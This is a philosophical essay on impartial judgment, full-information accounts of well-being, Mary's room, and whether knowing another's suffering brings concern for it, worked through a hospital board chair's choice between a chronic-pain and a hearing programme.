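In her 1970 lectures on Kant's political philosophy, the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt said that people become impartial by taking the viewpoints of others into account, not by finding a higher standpoint that settles the dispute from outside. She took the idea from Kant's remarks about an "enlarged mentality" and described it as training one's imagination to "go visiting". In her view, a person judges better the more standpoints she has considered.

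Arendt's account so far resembles Smith's, but she denied that she was recommending empathy. Visitors remain themselves and think from where somebody else stands, without trying to feel what their hosts feel or adopt their opinions. In an earlier lecture course, she gave the example of looking at a slum dwelling and asking how she would feel if she had to live there. Her answer might well differ from the residents', because time and hopelessness may have dulled their sense of how outrageous their conditions are.

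Arendt's visitor therefore imagines herself in the residents' situation, as Smith describes at the start of his book, but keeps her own tastes instead of imagining being them, as he describes at the end. This lets her notice what the residents have stopped noticing, but she could also repeat the chair's mistake about the concerts. She might find a noisy, crowded street unbearable, while the people who live there would miss it terribly if they had to leave. Arendt could answer that the visitor should consider more standpoints, including those of neighbours who disagree with each other. That would correct her eccentricities, but it would do less about ignorance that all the visitors share, such as not knowing what it is like to be in pain for ten years.

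Arendt says more about how to consider standpoints than about whose to consider. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen addressed the second question in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He calls impartiality "closed" if the judging procedure draws only on members of a particular group, such as the citizens of one country, and "open" if judges must also consider how things look to people outside the group. He classes Rawls's veil of ignorance as closed, because the parties behind it all belong to the same society, and Smith's spectator as open, because he can come from anywhere.

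A closed procedure can be fair to every member and still leave their shared prejudices in place. Smith's example, which Sen also uses, is the killing of newborns in ancient Greece, a custom so familiar that even the philosophers accepted it. A fair vote in Athens would presumably have upheld the practice, while someone from a place without it would have been more likely to question it. Closed procedures can also neglect outsiders whom a decision affects, and they run into difficulty when the decision changes who belongs to the group, as population policies do.

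Sen gives two reasons for listening to someone. The decision may affect her, so her interests count, or she may see something others have missed, which is useful even if she has nothing to gain or lose. Gert's definition of impartiality concerns only the first reason, so someone can be outside his group G and still be worth asking.

Imagine that the chair consults a woman in another city who was born deaf and has always used sign language. Neither programme will affect her. She tells him that she has never felt alone at a family dinner, because her whole family signs. He may conclude that the man on the hearing list is suffering partly because the people around him don't know how to talk to him. This doesn't show that the man's hearing is unimportant, and learning to sign at sixty is hard. But neither the chair nor the patient was likely to think of this cause, and the chair learned of it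 from the woman's account without having her experience.

### One mind and two lives

Arendt's visitor can skip some standpoints, but Firth's observer has to take up all of them at once, and it's not obvious that a single mind could do this. Philosophers have examined the problem most closely in a case that should be easier, where a person considers only the lives she might lead herself.

Full-information accounts hold that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant about your possible lives. They start from ordinary cases. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) imagines a thirsty man who wants what is in a glass until he learns that it's poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence attorney. Information improves our wants in both cases, so complete information seems likely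 to perfect them.

Full information would also make some desires disappear. As crazy88 and a co-author note in an essay on the forum LessWrong, someone who wants to see a film should check when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to check. Peter Railton's version, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is therefore based on what the fully informed person would want her actual self to want. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this fully informed person the "Ideal Advisor".

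Many of these theories require the advisor to know what each life would be like, as well as what would happen in it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) treats gaining this knowledge as the main reason to consult an informed self. If you have never tasted pineapple, you may have no desire for it, yet it might do you good because you would love it. He traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that the people to ask about two pleasures are those who know both. Sobel defends this reason for consulting an informed self, but in the earlier *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he concluded that the approach is unworkable because nobody could be informed enough.

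One of Rosati's examples is a choice between a religious and a secular life. Take Ruth, who is nineteen and grew up in a devout farming community. She can stay or go to university in a city where she will probably lose her faith. Her Ideal Advisor has to know what both lives are like and then say which one Ruth should want.

In what Sobel calls the report model, the advisor learns about the lives from descriptions. An accurate description of the city life might include the fact that Ruth would come to enjoy doubting what her teachers told her. To Ruth now, this could sound like a symptom of an illness. Sobel argues that no description is enough to evaluate some lives, and that the advisor must experience them first-hand.

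In the serial version of Sobel's experiential model, the advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all. If she lives the sceptical life first, she will later pray with her family while remembering decades of thinking that nobody was listening. The devout Ruth has no such memories, so the advisor still hasn't found out what that life is like for her. Reversing the order creates the same problem for the sceptical life, because the advisor would then live it remembering a lifetime of certainty. Sobel's own example is an Amish man who knows nothing about other ways of living. An advisor who remembers those other ways cannot have his experience. With ten lives to compare, there are more than three million possible orders, and in every one the advisor lives nine of the lives with memories from other lives.

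The amnesia version is meant to fix this. The advisor forgets each life before she begins the next, so she lives the devout life as a believer and the sceptical life as a sceptic. At the end she recovers all her memories and compares the lives.

At that moment she must be a particular person with a particular outlook. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life, from an outlook very different from the one she had while living it, may be quite unlike living it, so she might misjudge it even with perfect recall. He adds that remembering so many lives at once might drive her mad. One could require that the advisor be sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Ruth to advise her would stay sane through the process.

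Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Your tastes will be the same whichever ice cream you eat. But a person who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, one has to be a certain sort of person already. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one to the other.

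Loeb also worried that some experiences spoil a person's ability to appreciate different ones. A man who has lived through a famine can no longer find out what it's like to take dinner for granted. Innocence is the extreme case, because an advisor who has experienced everything else is by definition no longer innocent.

Ruth's choice raises another difficulty, which doesn't depend on the order of her memories. A fully informed advisor presumably knows whether God exists, so she can't share the sceptic's doubts if he does, or the believer's trust if he doesn't. Her complete factual knowledge gets in the way of complete experiential knowledge. Firth's observer, who is both omniscient and omnipercipient, has the same trouble. Firth could reply that the observer only has to imagine each state of mind, as a novelist does. Adults who once believed in Father Christmas can often remember the excitement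 of Christmas Eve without believing in him again. They know what believing was like, but that doesn't obviously equip them to say whether it was better than knowing the truth.

### How much the objections prove

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an Ideal Advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He also notes that her argument is aimed at an advisor who knows everything about a person's options. If "full information" meant everything the person herself was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept such an advisor. Ruth's advisor would then be an older, calmer Ruth who had spent a year in the city and talked to people who had left the community and others who had gone back.

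Many comparisons are also unaffected by these objections. The advisor doesn't need to settle her religious opinions to see that either of Ruth's lives would be better than forty years of wrongful imprisonment. The problem arises when each life shapes the standards by which the person living it would judge them both. This is serious for a theory that defines what is good for people, since such a theory should give an answer in every case, but less serious for someone who only wants to get a particular decision right.

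The LessWrong essay discusses a plan to guide a future AI system by working out what people would want if they knew more, but its proposal applies more generally. It would replace the single Ruth who remembers everything with a parliament of Ruths who have developed along different paths, and who vote and bargain with one another. The devout Ruth could then speak for her life without ever having doubted, and no Ruth would need amnesia.

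A parliament deals with another of Sobel's objections, which the essay calls "too many voices". A person's outlook changes as she gets older, so Ruth's fully informed self at twenty may disagree with her fully informed self at sixty, and there seems to be no principled way to choose between them. A parliament can include both. But as the essay acknowledges, no member has had all the experiences, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own life. A vote can produce a decision even if no one has made an accurate comparison, and someone also has to choose the members.

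### From one person's lives to everybody's

A judge who takes up many people's viewpoints faces several of Ruth's advisor's problems. If the chair spends the morning imagining chronic pain and the afternoon imagining deafness, the deafness may seem mild because the pain is still fresh in his mind. If he could somehow live each patient's life with no memory of the others, he would still have to compare the lives afterwards from some particular person's viewpoint. Smith's third person has a similar problem, because he has to judge from an equal distance between both parties, and nothing guarantees that he can keep what he learned from each of them when he does.

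Sobel's last objection also applies here. He feared that an advisor who had experienced perfection might decide that the limited person she was advising would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. She would be comparing that person's life with a better one and failing to see how good it was for the person living it. A chair with good hearing could make the same mistake about a deaf person without having experienced perfection.

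The chair's task is harder than the advisor's in one respect. All the lives she considers are Ruth's, whereas John Harsanyi's judge has to imagine having other people's characters as well as their circumstances. Matthew Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* objects that people have some attributes that a spectator couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. The chair might one day lose his hearing, but he couldn't have been born deaf, to other parents, in another century, and still be himself. This makes the task impossible if he has to be the person whose viewpoint he takes up, but his own parentage seems irrelevant if he only has to know what that person's experience is like.

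Rosati's other main argument has less force against a judge. She holds that a person's good must connect with something that person cares about, and she doubts that an Ideal Advisor's wishes would. In Norlin's example, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defends the full-information account by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A judge can largely avoid this dispute, because a fair ruling doesn't have to appeal to the person who loses, and the chair isn't telling any patient what to want. The chair should still worry if the patients don't recognise themselves in his picture of their lives.

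Having too many voices is also less of a problem for him. Disagreement among Ruth's possible selves is awkward for a theory of her good, because they are all supposed to speak for one person. A hospital board, by contrast, expects patients to disagree and needs a fair way to weigh what they say.

The chair's comparison is also narrower than Ruth's, because he only has to compare the difference each treatment would make to the people who got it, not whole lives. Years of pain or deafness can change someone's character, but a woman with a bad back usually keeps her religion and her sense of humour. Patients who have lived with both conditions would nearly meet Mill's requirement without any amnesia.

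Ruth's advisor has to be imaginary because nobody has lived the life Ruth would lead in the city. People who left the community before her can describe their own lives, but not hers. The chair, however, has to consider lives that people are already living. The woman who wakes at three every morning is two floors below the boardroom, and he can ask her about it.

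## What experience teaches that reports may not

The chair goes downstairs, and the woman with back pain answers his questions for an hour. She tells him that the pain burns low on her left side, and that by three in the morning no position relieves it. She has stopped lifting her grandson. When the chair thanks her and says he understands now, she kindly replies that he doesn't, and that nobody who hasn't had the pain could.

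She may be right, but it isn't obvious what she thinks he lacks. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about what Mary lacked in her black-and-white room, and their answers have different consequences for a judge. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch tells a version closer to the chair's case, in which Mary has a rare condition that stops her feeling any bodily pain. She knows the whole physiology of pain, works out a cure for her condition, takes it, and then burns her hand. She seems to learn something from the burn that she hadn't found in any textbook. The chair has had headaches and toothache, so he knows more than Mary did before the burn, but he has never had pain that went on for years.

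### If Mary learns a fact

Jackson originally thought that Mary learned a new fact. Someone could give him all the physical information about a living brain, he wrote in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), without telling him about "the hurtfulness of pains". His other example in that paper is Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles because he sees two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue, where everyone else sees one red. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he isn't looking, he sorts them into the same two piles again. Scientists could discover exactly how his eyes separate the wavelengths and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then gave other people eyes like Fred's, those people would say they finally knew what he had been trying to tell them. Jackson concludes that they can't have known everything about him before.

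On this view, the chair's file omits a fact about every patient on the pain list, and no doctor could add it. This is the worst result for someone who thinks a judge needs only the facts, because the chair would lack some of them.

The gap may be narrower than it sounds, though. Jackson points out that people with Fred's eyes would know one more thing about his experience, but still wouldn't know what it is like to be Fred. So the chair wouldn't have to take on the woman's whole character, as Smith's judge does, to learn the fact he is missing. He could also learn something about it from descriptions. In his 1986 paper, Jackson accepts that black-and-white lectures could teach Mary that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white differs from black, and people blind from birth know a good deal about colours. Similarly, the woman can tell the chair that her pain is more like holding a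 hot pan than like toothache.

After giving up the argument, Jackson held in *Postscript on Qualia* that the redness of red can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical world. If he is right, a sufficiently detailed file would omit nothing. But the chair would have to work out how the pain feels from a description of nerves and chemicals, and nobody knows how to do that.

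### If Mary already knew all the facts

David Lewis, an American philosopher, thought that Mary gains abilities. His example is Vegemite, a yeast spread that he had never tasted. People who have tasted it can recognise it, imagine it and, by imagining it, predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argues that knowing what an experience is like consists in having such abilities, and credits the idea to Laurence Nemirow. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

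Lewis imagines a machine that can store information, reason with it and answer questions. It can also recognise patterns, but only by making a template when someone shows it the pattern. If the machine has a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it still can't recognise the pattern, because it has no template. Lewis says it lacks no information, or at least lacks only information in a usable form.

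The chair would then have a complete file but no experience to use as a template. People who have tasted Vegemite can imagine eating Vegemite ice cream, but he couldn't imagine having chronic pain to find out how much he would give up to avoid it. He would like to carry out that experiment for the two lists. Patients who have had both conditions can do it for him, and he can add their results to the file. They can't as easily give him the ability to recognise the pain. If one patient talks about burning and another about a hot wire, he may not be able to tell whether they have the same kind of pain, so he will be worse at reading reports than someone who has had it.

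Jackson objected that Mary must gain more than abilities. Suppose she once heard a lecture about whether we can know anything about other minds. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from her own case. Her abilities don't change while she worries, so Jackson thinks she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact. Lewis's defenders may have more room to reply than critics usually suppose. Schwarz complains in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that nearly everyone takes Lewis to deny that any knowledge of facts is involved, because they overlook what he meant by "information".

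Mary's worry is a good one for a judge to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case by Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna also grows up without seeing colours, but she first moves to a place with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, where nothing has a usual colour that she has read about. She sees red, blue, green and yellow slides and can't tell which matches the colour other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She has experienced blue, but she doesn't yet know that this is the experience they have. Even a chair who had had back pain for ten years would need this woman's report to find out whether her pain was like his, and a chair without back pain would need her report too.

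Other philosophers think that Mary gains acquaintance, a direct awareness of the experience that is neither a fact nor an ability. Earl Conee's version, which Cath discusses at length in *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), requires only that she have the experience and notice it. Conee imagines a Mary who can't visualise anything. As she looks at the tomato, she surely knows what seeing red is like, although she can't imagine it. Nemirow replied that if she can't imagine seeing red, she may not know what it is like either.

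Michael Tye also defended acquaintance, but on his account, as Faulkner explains, it lasts only as long as the conscious experience. A judge could hardly meet a requirement for this kind of acquaintance. A chair who had recovered from chronic pain would no longer be acquainted with that pain. To be acquainted with both conditions when he voted, he would have to be deaf and in pain, and then he wouldn't be acquainted with the relief that either treatment would bring. Cath suggests a compromise, in which acquaintance explains how we know an experience while we are having it, and Lewis's abilities explain how we know it afterwards. Judges nearly always judge afterwards, so the abilities matter more to them.

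Many philosophers who believe that the world is entirely physical think instead that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares her with John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John. When he finds out where he is, he learns no new fact about anyone's location. Similarly, the chair may know every fact about the woman's pain without having the concept that people form by feeling such pain. The main difficulty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is explaining what is special about this new concept, since Mary could pick up any number of concepts without learning what red is like.

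The chair could have every fact and still lack something that matters to his vote. John already has all the facts about where people are, but he will keep looking for the Grand Canal until he realises where he is. A chair with a complete file could make a mistake of this kind if he couldn't connect what he had read with the choice in front of him. Whether Mary learns a fact therefore matters less to him than to philosophers of mind. He mostly needs to know how much of what he lacks he can get by listening to the woman.

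### How much she can tell him

Lewis thought that lessons could never teach anyone what a new experience is like. To know what a skunk smells like, you have to smell one. He allowed that future neuroscience, or magic, might put someone into the right state without the experience. Similarly, the philosopher L. A. Paul holds that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country can't know what it is like to be an impoverished woman in Ethiopia, and that she can't know what it is like to be him if she has never left her village.

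Yet people keep trying to learn from others what an experience is like. Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (2018) begins with Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam and wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and politicians thinking of sending them. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war, but she has interviewed hundreds of veterans about it. It would be strange to say she has learned nothing about what war is like.

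Cath argues that knowing what something is like is knowing the answer to a question, as knowing where to get good coffee is. People can have an answer without having it in the right way. Suppose a friend shows Mary a photograph of a café in Norwich and tells her that it serves the best flat white in the city. Mary now knows something true about where the best coffee is, but she couldn't walk there. Cath distinguishes three standards of knowledge about how an experience feels:

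- Gold: you know that it feels a certain way, and your idea of that feeling comes from attending to the experience when you had it yourself.
- Silver: your idea of the feeling comes from attending to different but relevantly similar experiences of your own.
- Bronze: you know that it feels that way, but not through any such experience.

Reports can't give people gold-standard knowledge of what an experience is like, but they can give them bronze and help them reach silver. Cath's example is an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has dealt with people who were badly injured, in shock or violent. When she reads veterans' accounts, she can work out which parts of her experience resemble theirs.

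The chair can do the same. He remembers four nights of toothache, and how tired he was when his children were small. For the hearing list, he remembers a dinner in Lisbon where he caught one word in five and smiled whenever the others did. The patients can tell him which of these memories to use and how their own experience differs. For example, his toothache ended with a dentist's appointment, and at the dinner in Lisbon he could have spoken English to the person beside him.

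In the later book, however, Cath takes up a suggestion that some simple sensations have no parts to share with others, so no similar experience would help anyone imagine them. Exploring Tokyo as a tourist, by contrast, consists of many smaller experiences, and someone who has visited other cities can imagine most of them fairly well. Chronic pain probably involves both kinds of experience. The chair may be unable to imagine the burning itself, but he can probably make a decent attempt at imagining the sleeplessness and the cancelled plans.

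People can also know what something is like more or less fully. Cath compares two women who have never been to war. One has studied only the guilt and shame that soldiers feel, while the other has also studied their comradeship and elation, and so knows better what war is like. A veteran knows it better in another sense, from experience. So someone who has never had an experience may know more about how it varies than someone who has. The woman downstairs has gold-standard knowledge of one bad back. A nurse who has worked in the pain clinic for twenty years but never had back pain may know much more about how the patients on the list differ, and the chair is deciding for all of them.

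### Why she can't simply hand it over

People often learn a fact from someone else without fully understanding it. For example, a patient can learn from his doctor that he has arthritis in his ankle, even if he only vaguely understands what arthritis is and couldn't read the scan himself. Faulkner uses cases like this to argue that Mary's lack of a concept, or of the right abilities, doesn't by itself explain why she can't learn what red is like from someone who has seen it.

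On his own explanation, you can know that E = mc² on a physicist's authority because she could in principle give reasons that would let you know it for yourself. The woman with back pain can't do this for the chair, because her grounds for knowing what the pain is like are apparent only from her point of view. If she puts them into words, she gives him a description that someone with another point of view can understand, but the description leaves out what made it her kind of knowledge.

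Faulkner thinks the chair may still learn what an experience is like by imagining it. You can probably imagine a friend playing the opening of Beethoven's Fifth on a harmonica, even if you have never heard it, because you remember your friend, the sound of a harmonica and the tune. Mary can't do the same for a red tomato, since she has no colours to remember. Optimism about learning from reports is therefore justified only when the listener's imagination has enough to draw on.

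Faulkner also thinks that a listener has to take the speaker's word for what she tells him and then try to imagine it as she describes it. The chair could instead treat the woman's eight out of ten like a thermometer reading, as a number that tends to go with certain outcomes. He might learn a lot from it, but he wouldn't be trying to see the matter from her side.

Faulkner and Cath disagree about what to call the results. Faulkner doesn't count bronze as knowledge of what an experience is like, but thinks that successful imagination gives knowledge no worse than experience does. Cath's grading seems more useful for the chair, who can rarely be sure that his imagination has succeeded and would do well to treat its results as approximate. But neither philosopher thinks that reading the file is enough to give him the knowledge the woman has.

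### Choosing without having been there

Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person can't know what it is like before having it. Her main example is having a first child. Many couples decide whether to have one by imagining what life would be like with and without a child and comparing the two. Paul argues that this isn't rational, because they can't know what having a child is like until they have one, so they can't work out even approximately how good or bad the experience would be for them.

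If the same reasoning applied to judges, the chair couldn't assign any value to relieving chronic pain, because he doesn't know what such pain is like, and he might as well toss the coin. This conclusion is hard to believe, and there are at least two ways to resist it.

Cath replies that Paul's argument uses "knowing what it is like" in two senses. If she means gold-standard knowledge, which only parents have, then people can't know in advance what parenthood is like, but it is doubtful that they need such knowledge to estimate its value. Someone who has babysat, brought up younger brothers and talked to many parents may have enough silver-standard knowledge to make a reasonable estimate before having a child.

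In a 2015 paper, Elizabeth Harman also denies that people are so ignorant of parenthood beforehand. She argues that even if they were, they could decide rationally by relying on what others tell them about how such lives go. On this view, a woman who has no idea what motherhood feels like might still have good reason to believe she would be glad to be a mother, because mothers who resemble her in the relevant ways have told her that they are.

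Harman's reply works better for the chair than for a prospective parent. The parent has to guess which other parents she will resemble. The chair doesn't have to predict how he would cope with a bad back, because the people whose pain he is weighing already have it and can tell him how their lives are going. But he must be careful whom he asks about what. The woman who has signed since childhood and the man who lost his hearing at sixty are both deaf, and they would give very different accounts of life as a deaf person, of which only the man's is about the loss that the programme would treat.

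### What it is like and how bad it is

Most people have never had a kidney stone, but they know it is much worse than a stubbed toe, because people who have had both say so. They know roughly how bad it is without knowing what it is like. Paul's argument works only if such knowledge is impossible, at least for experiences of an entirely new kind, and Harman's reply works only if it is possible.

The two kinds of knowledge are connected. Mørch argues that before the burn, Mary could know that people try to avoid pain, but that she learns from the burn why they do. Guy Kahane has suggested that she would also learn why pain is bad, which is a moral claim. After the burn, she finds it hard to conceive of people seeking out terrible pain for its own sake, though before it would have seemed no stranger to her than a different law of physics. This is a real gain in understanding, but the chair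 already accepts that patients want to be rid of their pain. To decide how to vote, he needs to know how much they want it, and they can tell him that without making him understand why.

The strength of a sensation can also differ from how bad it is. Mørch mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients report feeling pain that they have no inclination to avoid. This is an extreme case, but it should make the chair wary of the scores in his file. A patient who rates her pain at eight may be telling him how strong it is, when he needs to know how much it troubles her.

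Suppose a doctor could make the chair feel exactly what the woman feels at three in the morning, for one hour. He would know what that hour is like, but he wouldn't have learned from it about her four years of such nights, the job she gave up in the second year, or her grandson. Those are facts about how long the pain lasts and what it prevents, and he can learn them from the file or by asking her. He might not even have learned what the hour is like for her, because he would know throughout that it was going to end, and she doesn't.

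So the chair can separate the questions he has been asking about each condition. He needs no special experience to establish how long it lasts and what it prevents. Knowing what it is like requires experience or a good deal of imagination, and he will have to settle for an approximation. Only someone who has experienced the condition can judge how bad it is, but the chair can learn this from that person without having experienced it himself.

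Suppose eleven patients are on both lists. The chair asks each which condition they would rather be rid of, and seven choose the pain. He asks how long they have had each one, because someone who lost her hearing last month may not yet know what living without it involves. He also asks what they had in mind when they answered, in case some were thinking only of their worst nights. He now has a fairly good reason to vote for the pain programme.

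If he then spent an hour in the woman's pain and wanted to change his vote, he would have to ask why. The experience might have corrected his evidence by showing him that the pain was worse, or less bad, than the patients had managed to convey. Or the pain might be fresher in his mind than the deafness. He would find it hard to tell which had happened without going back to the eleven patients.

The chair may understand "much worse than toothache" only because he has had toothache. Before she burned her hand, Mary could have read the same answers and put the two conditions in the right order without any idea of the size of the difference. But the patients could express that difference in terms of things she cares about. If one of them would give up three years of life to be free of the pain and one year to get her hearing back, Mary can understand how much worse the pain is, since she has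 years of her own to lose.

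## Whether knowing another's suffering brings concern for it

After an hour at the woman's bedside, the chair has a fair idea of how bad her pain is. He could remember everything she told him and still not care. If so, it's natural to feel that he must have missed something. Several philosophers argue that nobody could be indifferent to suffering if they really knew what it was like, or how much the sufferer wanted to be rid of it. If any of them is right, a judge who knew enough about the patients would care about them without needing a separate motive.

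### Feeling pain for the first time

When Mary burned her hand, having never felt pain before, she seemed to learn why people avoid it. Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, uses someone in her position to make a point about reasons. He is arguing against internalism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on what she wants. One can set out the argument in four steps:

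1. Before the burn, Mary knows everything that a person can know without feeling pain, including what she wants.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns that she has a reason to make this feeling stop, because of what it is like.
3. If her reasons depended only on her wants, she would have had nothing of this kind left to learn.
4. So her reasons don't depend only on her wants.

Kahane thinks that the argument also causes trouble for other theories on which people's attitudes create value.

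An internalist will probably attack the third step. On the internalist's view, the burn gives Mary a new reason because it gives her a new and very strong desire, and she notices this reason. She could even have predicted that if she were ever in pain, she would want it to stop and would then have a reason to stop it. For Kahane's argument to work, she must learn not only that her prediction has come true, but also that the feeling itself makes stopping it worthwhile. The internalist thinks it is worthwhile because she wants to be rid of the feeling.

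It seems to most people with a burned hand that they want the pain to stop because it is awful, and it would be odd to say that it is awful because they want it to stop. But patients with pain asymbolia say they feel pain and don't mind it, and pain that nobody minds doesn't seem bad. This suggests that pain is bad because people mind it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, replies that even if the pain these patients feel isn't bad, ordinary pain can still be bad because of how it feels.

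Other critics deny that there are any facts about badness for Mary to learn. Mørch quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that moral facts don't force themselves on us as experiences do. She also quotes Kahane's answer that the badness of pain does so through an experience. She adds that a sceptic could copy Lewis's reply about colour and say that perhaps Mary gains only an ability, such as the ability to condemn pain and mean it. Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the philosophy of motivation, normativity, and self-knowledge*, is closer to Kahane, and takes seriously the idea that people can learn by introspection that their own pain is bad.

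Suppose a nurse Mary trusts had told her before the burn that pain is bad and that she would have every reason to avoid it. Mary would then have known this on the nurse's word, which is how people know most of what they know about medicine. So the burn couldn't have taught her that pain is bad.

The burn could still have taught Mary why pain is bad. With only the nurse's word, she might suppose that pain is bad because it is a sign of injury. She would see little point in treating a back that healed years ago and still hurts, or in taking a painkiller for a headache she knows is harmless. The burn would correct her immediately, but so could the nurse, by adding that pain is bad because of how it feels and is just as bad when the body is undamaged. Whenever Mary is about to make a mistake of this kind, someone who has felt pain can tell her what she is missing. After the burn she no longer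 needs that person, and she can deal with cases the nurse never thought to mention. This would matter a good deal to a judge with hundreds of varied cases ahead of her, but less to a chair who has one vote to cast and can go downstairs to ask questions.

Neither the burn nor the nurse has yet made Mary care about anyone else. The burn gives her a strong motive to run her own hand under the tap. To extend that concern to the man in the next bed, she has to infer that his pain is bad too, since it feels much like hers. That inference is very easy, but a person can make it without being moved by it.

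### Acquaintance with somebody else's pain

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Emad Atiq wants an argument that could persuade a man who cares nothing for other people and is proud of it. Such a man thinks that he sees the world objectively and that morality is a con. Philosophers since Plato have tried to show him his mistake, but he suspects them of inventing their premises to prove him wrong. Atiq therefore begins with a theory of perception that has nothing to do with ethics. According to this theory, acquaintance is a distinct kind of knowledge, so someone with a headache knows the headache itself as well as truths about it.

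Atiq takes suffering to consist of a particular pain and a particular felt aversion to that pain, both of which the sufferer is acquainted with. Atiq's next premise is that nothing in the pain or the aversion marks it as belonging to one person. Atiq draws on David Hume, who looked inward and found heat, cold, love and hatred, but never a self that had them. For readers who find this too extreme, Atiq offers a milder version, on which people may be aware of having a headache even though nothing in the headache marks it as theirs. We can imagine two people with a shared brain who both feel a single headache, each believing that nobody else feels it.

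If that is right, anyone acquainted with the woman's pain at three in the morning, and with her aversion to it, would feel both just as she does. He would have the aversion himself rather than observe it, so he would want her pain to stop. He couldn't be indifferent, though Atiq doesn't claim that this desire would be his strongest or that he would necessarily act on it.

Something close to this may have happened to Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a band of tissue. When one is hurt, both cry. But after a fall while sledging, Krista said that she had felt her sister's pain and that it hadn't hurt her. Atiq suspects that the connection carried only part of the feeling, mentions their mother's report that both girls eventually cried, and is unsure what to make of the case. It shows how much the argument depends on requiring acquaintance with the aversion as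 well as the pain. Because of that requirement, the case doesn't refute the argument. But being acquainted with an aversion, in Atiq's sense, means feeling averse, so it's not very surprising that acquaintance with suffering brings a wish to end it.

Atiq then denies that ordinary people are ever acquainted with one another's suffering. A surgeon can see the damaged tissue but not the pain. Even a chair who had suffered exactly similar back pain for ten years would be acquainted only with his own. Atiq thinks that lacking this knowledge can still explain why people fail to care, even though the knowledge is impossible to have. He compares them to a mathematician who never wins a prize because the statement he spent his life trying to prove can't be proved.

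Even the kindest nurse isn't acquainted with other people's suffering in this way, so the lack of such acquaintance can't explain how she differs from the callous man. Atiq accepts this and suggests that it may be no bad thing, since decent people also do less than a demanding morality would require. But if nobody is acquainted with anyone else's suffering, then everyone who has helped a stranger cared without such acquaintance. Atiq's argument, if it works, shows that acquaintance would be enough to produce concern, but it also implies that concern doesn't depend on it, which matters more for judges.

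### The sadist and the man who leaves the ward

Atiq uses empathy to distinguish the nurse from the callous man. When the nurse imagines a patient's pain and becomes distressed, she is acquainted only with her own distress. But her distress is unpleasant, like the patient's pain, and it can seem to her that she is feeling what the patient feels. Atiq regards this as an approximation to the knowledge she can't have, much as a scientific theory can be approximately true.

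Her next action tests what Atiq calls intellectual courage, the readiness to hold on to knowledge that is hard to bear. If she could really see into the patient's mind, she could make the sight more bearable by relieving the pain, or she could ask a neuroscientist to take away her power to see it. The second choice is like leaving a bank statement unopened. Atiq thinks people show the same weakness when they distract themselves from their empathic distress, or take a pill to stop it, while the other person is still suffering.

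According to Atiq, the philosopher Colin Marshall argues in *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018) that a compassionate person's distress resembles the pain she is responding to, and that this resemblance puts her "in touch" with that pain. Marshall therefore thinks that compassionate people have a valuable kind of contact with reality that indifferent people lack. Atiq thinks that compassionate people, like everyone else, lack the most direct contact, but that they respond better to lacking it.

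Suppose the chair can't bear the woman's story and leaves after ten minutes. He was distressed while he listened, so by Marshall's standard he was in touch with her pain. Atiq objects that the chair now knows what pain is like and will still know after he leaves, so Marshall needs to explain why he should have stayed to help. He doesn't obviously fail Marshall's test of accuracy either. His aversion was to his own distress, as hers is to her own pain, so it closely resembled hers.

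Atiq can explain more clearly what went wrong, which is that the chair gave up something he was coming to know because it was unpleasant to know. People usually look away from things because something else interests them more, which isn't cowardly, but the chair left because of what he was hearing.

This is a real failing, but it is only loosely connected with whether someone helps. Suppose the chair, having fled, votes for the pain programme so that he will never have to hear such a story again. Another board member sits with the woman every afternoon and bears all of it, but forgets to come to the meeting. That member has the courage the chair lacks, yet it is the chair who gets the woman treated. Atiq says relieving the suffering is the only psychologically workable way for an empathic person to face it. But hospital chaplains face much suffering they can't relieve, and a surgeon may have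 to put her distress aside because it would make her hands shake.

The sadist is a harder case because he pays attention to his victim's suffering. Gularte (2023) argues in *Suffering is bad* that someone with an experiential understanding of suffering couldn't value it for its own sake. A good reason to think so is that, to understand his victim's agony in this way, the sadist must have something like it in his own mind. If he enjoys that experience, it becomes less unpleasant and stops being like hers. He therefore can't have an accurate experience of what her suffering is like and enjoy that experience at the same time.

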